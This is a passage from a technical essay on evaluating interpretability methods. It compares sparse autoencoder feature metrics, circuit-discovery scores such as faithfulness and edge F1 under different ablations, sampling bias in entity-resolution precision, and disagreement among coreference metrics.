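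Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found well-described latents that a second training run did not reproduce. One latent activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent's nearest counterpart in the second run's SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and activated on a few characters inside longer words.

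### A key by construction

Researchers can avoid the problem of the missing key by inventing the features themselves. *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features, each a direction in a space of 768 dimensions. With so many directions in so small a space, they inevitably overlap. The program generates each artificial activation as follows:

1. It decides which features are active. Each has its own base probability, from 0.4 for the most common to 0.0005 for the rarest, and some tend to occur together.
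2. It enforces a hierarchy. There are 128 trees, in which each feature above the bottom level has four children. A tree has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features, so the trees contain 10,880 in all, and the other 5,504 stand alone. A child can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of the same parent can be active at a time, much as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.
3. It gives each active feature a strength, which for a child depends partly on its parent's strength.
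4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results, together with a constant vector.

About 34 features are active at once, and the SAE receives only their sum. Its recommended size is 4,096 latents, because researchers assume that real SAEs also have far fewer latents than a language model has features.

Each latent gets an F1 against the feature whose direction it matches best. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, averaged about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available. Their accuracy was 0.9998, but mainly because most features are inactive most of the time. Because each latent is matched to only one feature, at least 12,288 features have no latent and are left out of the SAE's average, so an F1 of 0.88 doesn't mean that the SAE recovered 88% of the features.

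*SynthSAEBench* describes its benchmark as a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that features are directions that add up, and the benchmark's data is built that way, so an SAE that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is reasonable, but it also depends on other settings, such as the number of features and how strongly they are correlated. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges that nobody knows these values for a language model. On the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, TopK SAEs recovered far more features than other designs, but that advantage did not carry over to a language model. A good score on artificial data is even weaker evidence than a bad one, since real models may have kinds of structure that the data lacks.

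An artificial key is perhaps most useful for testing other metrics. Chanin, who also worked on *SynthSAEBench*, trained 35 SAEs on its data and checked whether popular scores rose with the SAEs' true quality. One score, spurious correlation removal, measures how well switching off a few latents removes a misleading association from a classifier. When the test switched off many latents, the score was negatively correlated with true quality. Interpretability scores can't be checked this way, because they need real text and the artificial features have no meaning to describe.

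### Agreement between training runs

Without any key, researchers can still train an SAE twice and see whether it learns the same latents. Published results look contradictory at first.

| Study | SAEs | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two runs on Llama 3 8B, 131,000 latents | Share of latents with the same counterpart by encoder and by decoder, both with a cosine of at least 0.7 | 30% |
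| Paulo and Belrose | Two runs on Pythia-160M, 32,768 latents | The same | 42% |
| *Position* | Three runs on Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Mean cosine of matched dictionary vectors | 0.80 |

*Position* argues from its result that high agreement is attainable, but much of the contrast comes from the measures. If ten matched pairs all had a cosine of 0.69, their mean would be 0.69 but none would count as shared. The SAEs in *Position* had half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's on the same model, and agreement falls as SAEs grow. *Position* also reports the settings that gave the highest agreement.

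Agreement depends strongly on how often a latent is active. In *Position*, the rarest latents had a mean cosine of 0.51 with their counterparts and the most common had 0.96. The overall mean is therefore a poor guide to latents for rare things, which may be the ones a researcher looking for unusual behaviour cares about.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, enough to estimate how often each latent reappears. About half of the latents had a close counterpart in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth had one in at most 5%. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Each unstable latent was active less than half as often on average, but the larger set still had more activations in total.

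They also repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights. Written descriptions of the resulting latents could still score well, much as Heap and colleagues had found, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Measuring agreement between runs can therefore reveal a failure that the description scores don't show.

High agreement still doesn't show that the latents are right. An older SAE design with a simple penalty on activity had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK, but it explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). If the training objective rewards a "bird" latent for staying inactive on penguins, every run may learn the same gap, just as two annotators who follow the same bad handbook will agree.

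Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In one of *Position*'s artificial tests, SAEs had 160 latents for 80 true features. Their match with the true features was 0.95, but their match with each other was only 0.77. *Position* explains that several latents can fit one feature about equally well, so different runs end up with different selections. The scoring rule probably adds to the gap, because the match with the true features covers only the 80 best pairs, while the match between runs covers all 160 latents, including the spare ones.

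### How much data two runs need to agree

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used the strict definition of a shared latent from Paulo and Belrose. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, shared latents | ReLU, shared latents |
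|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. Sparse probing results hardly depended on the amount of data, and interpretability scores sometimes fell with more data. So an SAE can do well on the usual tests even when almost none of its latents closely match the reference's.

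Even two fully trained SAEs may share only 30% or 42% of their latents, so the 28.9% figure might mean that 50 million tokens is nearly enough. But the two runs may have started from the same random weights, which could have raised the figure. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same index number in both SAEs. Among thousands of latents, that would be an odd coincidence if the starting weights were different. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched latents across layers of Gemma, since all the SAEs in that collection started from the same random seed. Two 500-million-token runs from different seeds would show how high the figure could go.

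Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data should make two runs converge on the same features under four conditions. Both runs must have the same training objective, their samples must become representative of the same data, and training must come close to the best solution. The fourth condition, which more data can't guarantee, is that all the best solutions contain the same features, apart from their order.

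### Is there one correct set of features?

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case against a single correct set in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested SAEs of different sizes for completeness and atomicity.

To test completeness, they inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent with no close match in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Adding one with a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was now counted twice.

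To test atomicity, they trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first. A latent for "Einstein" broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The training objective helps explain why an SAE learns such composite latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine latents, one for each combination, need only one. An SAE with enough latents will learn the nine because they are sparser, although the six are more basic.

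Leask and colleagues conclude that researchers should choose an SAE's size to suit the task, and say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They are right to be unsure, because their evidence is about what SAEs learn. In the example, the six colours and shapes are a canonical set that the larger SAE fails to find. Paulo and Belrose similarly attribute the disagreement between runs to a training objective with many local optima, which would exist whether or not the model had a unique set of features.

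*Position* replies with a theorem from sparse coding. Suppose that every input is a sum of at most k dictionary vectors and that no two different sums of this kind give the same result. Then, with enough suitable inputs, any two dictionaries that reproduce the data exactly must be the same, except for order and scaling. A TopK SAE allows exactly k active latents, so *Position* expects separate runs to agree. In a small artificial test with 16 features, the SAE's match with the ground truth was 0.97.

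The theorem is hard to apply to a real SAE. It guarantees uniqueness with k·C(d, k)² inputs, where d is the number of latents, k is the number active at once, and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from d. For 16 latents with three active, this is 940,800. For 16,384 latents with only two active, it is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶. Far fewer may be enough in practice, since the artificial test used 50,000. Real SAEs also don't reproduce their data exactly, and according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether their dictionaries meet conditions of this kind. Checking the related condition in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) is NP-hard, so nobody can expect to do it for a large dictionary.

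Another theorem, in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), doesn't need a probabilistic model of the data or a known number of features, but it requires that different features seldom occur together. In language they often do. For example, any text about penguins is also about birds.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that much of this mathematics also assumes that true factors generated the data. Such mathematics can be used to test whether a method would recover those factors, but it can't show that a language model has such factors.

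Gerasimov and colleagues take a position in between. The unstable latents differ from run to run, but together they cover much the same region of activation space. In an artificial test, the researchers gave 80 features independent directions and squeezed another 20 into one plane. SAEs found the 80 nearly every time, while a given latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers had put all 20 features there themselves, so a feature can be real even if SAEs don't recover it consistently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent.

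None of this settles the question, but a scorer may not need an answer. MUC and ACE differ on whether "union" in "union members" counts as a mention, but that difference has no bearing on whether the union exists. A score against either key is meaningful as long as the reader knows which key was used. Scoring latents against a list of concepts is meaningful on the same condition, provided the researcher doesn't then call those concepts the model's own features.

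### Small benchmarks and large databases

The choice of texts affects a score even when the annotation rules are the same. Stoyanov and colleagues divided the phrases a resolver has to link into nine classes. The resolver averaged 0.89 on names that exactly repeat an earlier name and 0.18 on common nouns that share no word with an earlier mention. The exactly repeated names made up 31% of cases in ACE 2005 but only 16% in ACE 2004. The researchers predicted the resolver's score on each collection from the mix of classes alone, and the correlation between predicted and real scores was 0.73. Without MUC-6 the correlation was 0.91, although that leaves only five collections.

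Size matters even more in entity resolution. The number of matching pairs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the database, but the number of non-matching pairs grows with the square of its size. Binette and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a program whose precision over a whole database was 52%. They repeatedly sampled people, kept all of those people's records and computed precision within the sample. The estimates were usually close to 100% and never below 80%.

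Scoring links on a sample of people can overstate precision. Suppose 52 of 100 links are right, and we sample one person in ten. A correct link joins two records of the same person, so about a tenth of the correct links remain. A wrong link joins two different people and remains only if the sample includes both, which happens about one time in a hundred. That leaves about 5.2 correct links and 0.48 wrong ones, so measured precision rises from 52% to 92%. Sampling one person in a hundred would raise it to 99%. Recall is unaffected because the sample includes all of each sampled person's records.

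This can reverse a comparison. Suppose program A finds 90% of the matches with a precision of 52%, and program B finds 80% with a precision of 95%. On the whole database, A has an F1 of 0.66 and B has 0.87. On a sample of one person in a hundred, nearly all the wrong links disappear, so A has an F1 of 0.94 and B has 0.89.

Binette and colleagues correct the estimate by using the program's output for the entire database, which they do know. They count the correct links among the sampled people, scale that number up to the full population and divide by the number of links in the full output. If a sample of one person in a hundred contains 5,200 correct links, the whole database should have about 520,000. If the program made a million links, its estimated precision is 52%. When the sample favours people with many records, as the one for PatentsView did, each person's count also needs a weight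 to compensate. In simulations based on PatentsView data, true precision ranged from 60% to 90% while the uncorrected estimates stayed near 100%.

### Rare latents on a balanced sample

Researchers who test descriptions of latents often deliberately include a higher share of activating texts than occurs naturally, because such texts are rare. In detection scoring, a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), a language model reads a description and judges which of several texts fit it. For each latent, Paulo and Belrose used 100 texts that activated it and 100 that did not.

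Suppose that a description fits 95% of the tokens on which a latent is active and wrongly fits 5% of the others. On a balanced sample it is right 95% of the time. The table shows what happens in a million tokens of ordinary text. The middle rows use the average rates that Gerasimov and colleagues report for stable and unstable latents. Precision here is the share of tokens fitting the description on which the latent is active. (If the latent counts as the prediction instead, this figure is its recall.)

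| Latent active on | Active tokens that fit | Inactive tokens that fit | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tokens | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 0.44% | 4,180 | 49,780 | 7.7% |
| 0.18% | 1,710 | 49,910 | 3.3% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

In *Position*'s TopK SAE, most latents were active on between 54 and 1,200 tokens per million, and about one in six was active on fewer than 54, so the last row isn't an extreme case.

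The problem is less severe in detection scoring, which judges whole texts. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, about 1% of 100-token texts will contain an active token, assuming the activations are spread out. With the same true positive rate of 95% and false positive rate of 5%, now applied to texts, precision is 16%, still far below the 95% on the balanced sample.

Using AUC instead of accuracy on a balanced sample, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) does for detection, makes little difference. AUC compares active texts with inactive ones in pairs, so it doesn't depend on how rare the active texts are. This makes it convenient for comparing latents that activate at different rates, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms the description would produce in use.

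A larger obstacle is that 100 inactive texts are too few. Even if the description produces no false alarms on them, its true false alarm rate could be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. For a latent active in 1% of texts, a description that makes no errors on the test could therefore still have a precision as low as about 25%. To support a precision above 50%, a researcher would need about 300 inactive texts with no false alarms, and many more for rarer latents.

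A balanced sample is still a sensible way to measure how many active texts a description covers, because a random sample would contain hardly any active texts. Running an SAE over a large body of text takes little compute, so a researcher can count exactly how often a latent is active there. As in the correction for databases, the researcher can then combine that count with the coverage from the balanced sample and a false-alarm rate from a large random sample to get the precision in ordinary text. Unlike the PatentsView team, who had the program's links for the whole database, the researcher still has to pay for a language model to judge each inactive text.

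### The weights inside F1

F1 falls sharply when false alarms outnumber correct answers, so computing it on ordinary text would expose the problem. It has a different weakness, which Hand and Christen, in *A note on using the F-measure for evaluating data linkage algorithms*, described in 2018. They rewrote F1 as an ordinary weighted average:

F1 = pR + (1 − p)P, with p = true matches / (true matches + predicted matches)

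For the news item about Victoria Chen, the key has nine links and the response has five, so recall gets a weight of 9/14 and precision a weight of 5/14. If a system proposed 27 links, recall would get a weight of only 1/4. Hand and Christen object that the importance of missed and wrong links should depend on the problem and the user, but here it depends on the system under test.

The objection still applies in another form, even though one can argue that the changing weights come from the way they wrote the formula. F1 can also be defined, identically for every system, as twice the number of correct links divided by the total number of links in the system's answer and the reference answer. Under either definition, adding a link raises F1 on average if the chance that the link is right exceeds half the current F1. The system in the Chen example has an F1 of 0.57, so it gains from any link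 with more than a 29% chance of being right. A system with an F1 of 0.90 needs a chance above 45%. The weaker system can therefore improve its score with guesses that would lower the stronger system's score, however much a user minds wrong links.

Hand and Christen recommend comparing systems only at settings where they predict the same number of matches. For a latent, the natural version is to choose the activation threshold so that the number of inputs that activate the latent equals the number that contain the concept. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal. Because the threshold would depend on the labels, a fair test would have to set it on one set of inputs and score the latent on another.

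## Scoring circuits against reference circuits and by faithfulness

Researchers can score a circuit by precision and recall if they have a reference circuit to compare it with. They can also disable the rest of the model, run the circuit alone and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, which nobody can do with a coreference system's output.

Most of this work is on transformers, the networks behind language models. Their main components are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each word. These components are the nodes of a graph, and an edge runs from one node to a later one that receives its output. Every component can receive the outputs of all earlier layers, so even a small language model like GPT-2 Small has about 32,000 edges. The most popular test case is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the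 model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

### Comparing edges with a reference circuit

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) ask whether each edge is in the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand. Their search method, ACDC, starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output. It replaces the signal on one edge with that from a different prompt, and permanently deletes the edge if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold.

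On a task in which GPT-2 Small has to predict an end year later than the start year, ACDC kept 68 edges. All of them were in the circuit researchers had found by hand, so precision was 1. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts 235 edges in that circuit, so recall was probably much lower, at 0.29 if the two counts are comparable.

Accuracy over edges has the same weakness as the Rand index. Conmy and colleagues count 1,041 edges in the hand-found IOI circuit, so an empty circuit would classify about 97% of GPT-2 Small's edges correctly. They instead use an ROC curve, which plots the share of reference edges a method finds against the share of other edges it wrongly includes, as the threshold varies. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and 0.5 for guessing. An empty circuit gains nothing by this measure, but the large number of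 edges outside the reference circuit still inflates the score. A method that found all 1,041 edges and wrongly included 3% of the others would have an area of at least 0.97, although nearly half the edges in its circuit would be wrong.

The reference circuit may also be inaccurate. Conmy and colleagues warn that circuits found by hand probably include unnecessary edges and leave out important ones. Geng and colleagues' tests suggest that the quality of these circuits varies a lot. With the rest of the model disabled, the published IOI circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 99% of test prompts. A published circuit for completing Python documentation did so on only 34%, and three of four automated methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average.

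### Running the circuit alone

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, meaning that they overwrite its signals. There are three common ways to do this:

- Zero ablation replaces a signal with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation, also called activation patching, replaces it with its value on another prompt, such as an IOI sentence with different names.

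To turn the result into a score, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here C is the circuit, N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every component ablated. The measure m is the logit difference, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for a wrong one, before scores are converted into probabilities. Faithfulness rescales m against a baseline, so that the empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out parts of the full model that work against the correct answer.

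Coreference has no equivalent of faithfulness. Deleting a link from a system's output changes nothing in the text, so only a reader can decide whether the link was right. With a model, researchers can delete an edge and compare the output with the intact model's. Faithfulness scores therefore don't depend on what human annotators left out, and they don't penalise a circuit for differing from the one a researcher happened to find first. But the researcher has to choose which signals to overwrite, what to replace them with, which prompts to use and which part of the output to measure.

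### An example with three routes

Suppose a model has 100 edges, but only three routes from input to output matter for a task, and each route has two edges. Routes A and B each raise the logit difference by 3, and route C lowers it by 2. The full model's logit difference is therefore 4, and the empty circuit's is 0. A researcher has found route A by hand and published it as the reference circuit.

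| Circuit | Edges | Edge accuracy | F1 against the reference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 96% | 0 | 0.75 |
| A and B | 4 | 98% | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| A, B and C | 6 | 96% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Whole model | 100 | 2% | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Edge accuracy ranks the empty circuit above the one with all three routes. F1 avoids that mistake but gives route B zero, although B contributes as much to the task as A. Faithfulness scores A and B equally and gives the three routes together a perfect score. It also gives the whole model a perfect score, much as MUC gives perfect recall to a single entity that contains every mention.

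A search for the highest logit difference would return A and B and leave out C. Similarly, when Conmy and colleagues optimised for logit difference on IOI, their method missed attention heads that work against the correct answer. They could tell only because the circuit found by hand included those heads, so even an imperfect reference can show what a behavioural score misses.

### The ablation is part of the task

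Wang and colleagues, who published the IOI circuit, reported that it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference when they mean-ablated whole nodes and treated each word position separately. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in other ways in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Ablating edges rather than nodes raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% when they treated word positions separately. Scores fell when they used resample ablation instead of mean ablation or ignored word positions, and some combinations scored below 0%. The seven earlier studies they surveyed had all used different procedures.

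For some of these choices, one option is better. Miller and colleagues say that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. Choosing the replacement value is harder, which they show with a tiny transformer. Its algorithm is known because a program called Tracr compiled it from code. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". This calculation requires the position, which the transformer receives along one particular edge.

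That position signal is the same for every string, so the model still works when resample ablation replaces the signal on the edge with an identical copy, but fails when zero ablation removes it. Conmy and colleagues searched with resample ablation but compared the results with the edges needed under zero ablation, and their methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

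This resembles the disagreement between MUC and ACE over which phrases count as mentions. For IOI, zero ablation requires the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences leaves that part in place, so it tests only the choice between names. Either is reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score is hard to interpret unless the researcher states which one it measures.

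### Charging for size

Since the whole model is always perfectly faithful, a useful score has to take account of size. Mueller and colleagues do this by scoring a search method over many sizes. The method ranks the edges, and they build ten circuits from the ranking, with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges. They then plot faithfulness against size and compute two scores:

- The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
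- The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect.

Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that help with a task, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on it, including unwanted behaviour. In the example with three routes, the circuit with A and B scores best on CPR, at 1.50, while the circuit with all three routes scores best on CMD.

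*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly identifying harmful components. If a method adds route C, a real part of the mechanism, straight after A, faithfulness falls from 0.75 to 0.25 and the method's score gets worse. CMD describes that circuit accurately, because A and C together behave less like the full model than A alone, but it is a less fair measure of how well the method ranks edges.

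The penalty for circuit size is also weaker than it looks. Both areas use a linear scale for the fraction of edges, so circuits with more than half the edges account for half of the score. Suppose one method's circuits recover nothing up to 0.5% of the edges and everything from 1% upwards, while another's recover nothing up to 2% and everything from 5%. The benchmark would give them CMD scores of about 0.01 and 0.03, although the second method needs five times as many edges. A method whose circuits recover nothing until they include the whole model gets 0.75, not 1. Randomly ranked edges score between 0.68 and 0.75 in the benchmark, so readers should judge a CMD score against that range.

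Scorers also need a common unit of circuit size. Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as the corresponding fraction of them. Methods that select whole nodes do poorly by this measure because each node adds so many edges. But Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that not counting all of a node's outgoing edges can be misleading. They say most studies keep every outgoing edge of a selected node when they test a circuit, even if the search selected only a few of those edges. In their experiments, this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test with only the selected edges. If a circuit has 50 edges from 50 different nodes, and each node has 100 outgoing edges, such a test runs 5,000 edges.

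### Models with planted circuits

Researchers can avoid doubtful references by training a model to contain a circuit they have chosen. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, did this for 86 small transformers. They assigned each step of a known algorithm to particular components. During training, they swapped a component's activation for its value on another input and required the output to change as it would in the algorithm if the component had an assigned step, and to stay the same otherwise. An earlier training method had no requirement for components without an assigned step, and its models did some of their computation outside the intended circuit.

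On 16 of these models, ACDC found the planted edges significantly better than Subnetwork Probing did (p ≈ 0.0004). Comparisons based on hand-found circuits hadn't clearly separated the two methods. But the planted reference depends on the type of ablation. Under mean ablation only the components in the circuit affected the output, while under zero ablation others did too. The training may also disadvantage some methods. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, which might explain why Subnetwork Probing did worse than ACDC and why EAP, which estimates each edge's effect from gradients, did poorly. They didn't seem to hurt EAP-IG, a refined version of EAP, whose results were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. Each model also runs only one simple algorithm, whereas a language model does many things with the same components.

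Mueller and colleagues trained one model with a planted circuit for IOI, so they could score circuits both against a reference circuit and by faithfulness. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for the planted circuit, and CMD, a measure of faithfulness, for IOI in two ordinary language models.

| Search method | ROC area, planted circuit | CMD, GPT-2 Small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
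| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Ablate each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG-inputs (gradient estimate) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG-activations (gradient estimate) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (no ablation) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Ablating each edge in turn gives the best circuits for GPT-2 Small but the worst ranking of the planted edges. EAP-IG-inputs and information flow routes rank the planted edges equally well, but their CMD scores differ widely. The columns are only loosely comparable because they describe different models. A random ranking also scored 0.44 rather than 0.5, which suggests that one planted circuit gives a noisy result. Still, success at recovering known edges was a poor guide to faithfulness in a different model.

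### Many circuits for one behaviour

Scoring against a planted reference still assumes that there is one right circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check almost every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits in it that gave the right answer every time. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations.

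The median number of explanations found by this approach rose from 38 for networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 for those with five, and no network had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues skipped the densest circuits in these larger experiments, so the true totals are higher. However, some of the 85 circuits seem to differ only by an edge that has no effect. The networks were also tiny. A larger one, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, yielded 3,209 valid circuits, but the researchers searched only its last few layers, which were again three neurons wide. The number of explanations fell as they trained networks to compute more gates at once, up to about four.

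Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share only 96. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit outputs the right name on every test prompt. If one were the reference, the other would have an F1 of 0.08.

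This overlap is roughly twice the 46 or so edges that two random sets of those sizes would share, though Chen and colleagues call it close to chance. The penalty also made a low overlap more likely. Chen and colleagues' better evidence comes from 20 searches without the penalty, which differed only in their random starting points. The resulting circuits averaged 987 edges, and only 20 edges appeared in all of them.

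The test in these experiments was lenient, since a circuit only had to score the right name above the other name in the sentence. Routes A and B would both pass, although each has a faithfulness of 0.75. A stricter test leaves fewer alternatives. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method in two ways and compared the least similar pair of circuits from each. The pair shared 6% of its edges when the search required only the right answer, and 34% when it required matching the model's predictions for every possible next word. Much of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from lenient scoring, though a 34% overlap is still far from a unique answer.

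Bayat Makou and colleagues report more overlap between circuits. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for a copying task, using words of different frequencies. The circuits had different edges but worked about equally well on one another's words. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most of the circuits alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. The search method probably explains part of the contrast with the 20 GPT-2 circuits. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with resample ablation, changing only the order in which it visited attention heads. They found that 174 edges appeared in every circuit, about half of the average circuit's 353. With zero ablation, the shared portion was only 14%.

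### One circuit for two tasks

A circuit can also merge things that should be separate. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) studied addition and recalling which object is in which box, two tasks that Llama-3.1-8B handles differently. They searched for a circuit on each task and on an equal mixture of both, always keeping 5% of the model's edges.

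| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit is at least as faithful on each task as the circuit made for that task. MUC penalizes merging two entities by one link, but faithfulness doesn't penalize this merger. A size penalty doesn't help either, because all three circuits are the same size. The mixed circuit correctly identifies edges that suffice for both tasks. It is an error only if a researcher presents it as a single mechanism, which could easily happen if the two tasks looked like one.

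Rai and colleagues looked for such cases by varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four standard tasks. Each circuit remained faithful on the other variant's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In seven pairs, both circuits lost measurably more faithfulness than chance variation would explain. Yet the circuits in those seven pairs had a median overlap of 45%, which corresponds to an F1 of 0.62, while the two IOI circuits in GPT-2 that both chose the right name every time had an F1 of 0.08. The models and tests differ, but these results suggest that edge overlap is a poor measure of whether two circuits do the same thing. Running each circuit on the other's prompts is a more direct check, which isn't possible in coreference scoring.

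### Worse circuits with better scores

Geng and colleagues tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits of equal size correctly. They ran four search methods 30 times each on tasks in pretrained language models. Their faithfulness score compared the circuit's full set of predicted probabilities with the model's. On new prompts, they then measured how often each circuit gave the right answer, which for most tasks meant the intact model's answer. Under resample ablation, faithfulness gave the higher score to the circuit that was right less often in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method.

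Most of these mistakes were small. The preferred circuit was worse by one or two percentage points on average. Each of the 100 test prompts had three replacement prompts, so one point is three answers out of 300, and some of the reversals may be noise. Others may occur because a circuit can match the model's probabilities more closely overall and still get a few borderline answers wrong.

The errors were much larger with other ablations. In a separate experiment on the year task, Geng and colleagues made alternative circuits by exchanging edges in the published one. Faithfulness under resampling misranked 4% of pairs of these circuits. Under zero ablation it misranked 53%, and the preferred circuit was worse by 26 points on average. However, they judged the circuits' answers with the rest of the model resampled, which favored the resampling score. The 53% shows that the two ablations disagree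 about which circuit is better, and zero ablation counts as wrong because resampling was the standard.

They also tested whether the replaced signals cause such mistakes. For 100 misranked pairs, they restored the intact model's signals on some of the edges outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration reversed the ranking on both the original and new prompts. In 60, restoring about 5% of the groups of edges was enough. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and the same search might overturn some correct rankings too. But the result shows that the ranking of two circuits can depend on a few signals outside both.

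## When metrics disagree, and what averaging hides

Coreference metrics can disagree about which of two systems is better, even on the same texts with the same key. In a 2010 contest, two programs named "relax" and "sucre" received the annotated mentions of a set of Catalan texts and had only to group them. SemEval, which ran the contest, published these F1 scores:

| System | CEAF, mention-based | B-cubed | MUC | BLANC |
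|---|---|---|---|---|
| relax | 70.5 | 79.9 | 42.5 | 59.7 |
| sucre | 68.7 | 77.0 | 56.2 | 63.6 |

"Relax" had higher MUC precision than "sucre" (77.3% against 58.4%) but lower recall (29.3% against 54.1%). A contest has to name one winner, even though someone who mainly wanted to avoid wrong links would choose "relax" and someone who wanted to find more of the right ones would choose "sucre".

### The CoNLL average

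The organisers of the 2011 CoNLL contest asked other researchers which metric to use and heard that each had advantages and drawbacks. They settled on the average of MUC, B-cubed and CEAF that Denis and Baldridge had proposed in 2009, using the entity-based version of CEAF. They reasoned that MUC counts links, B-cubed mentions and CEAF entities, so each covers a different side of the task. Unequal weights might have suited a particular application better, but they had none in mind, so they weighted the three equally. *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task* (Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues, 2012) describes the next year's contest, which added Chinese and Arabic and kept the average.

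An equally weighted average can still give one metric more influence than the others. On the Catalan texts, an average of MUC, B-cubed and CEAF would be 64.3 for "relax" and 67.3 for "sucre". "Relax" scores higher on two of the three metrics, by 1.8 and 2.9 points, but "sucre" has the higher average because it leads by 13.7 points on MUC.

### Where averaging helps

The argument for averaging the metrics is that their different faults may offset each other. We can test this on earlier examples by averaging their three scores. Each row compares two responses, one clearly better than the other.

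| Better response | Worse response | Average, better | Average, worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halves of the American administration's entity | One half only | 67.8 | 55.6 |
| Small entity merged with a large one | Two large entities merged | 84.8 | 78.4 |
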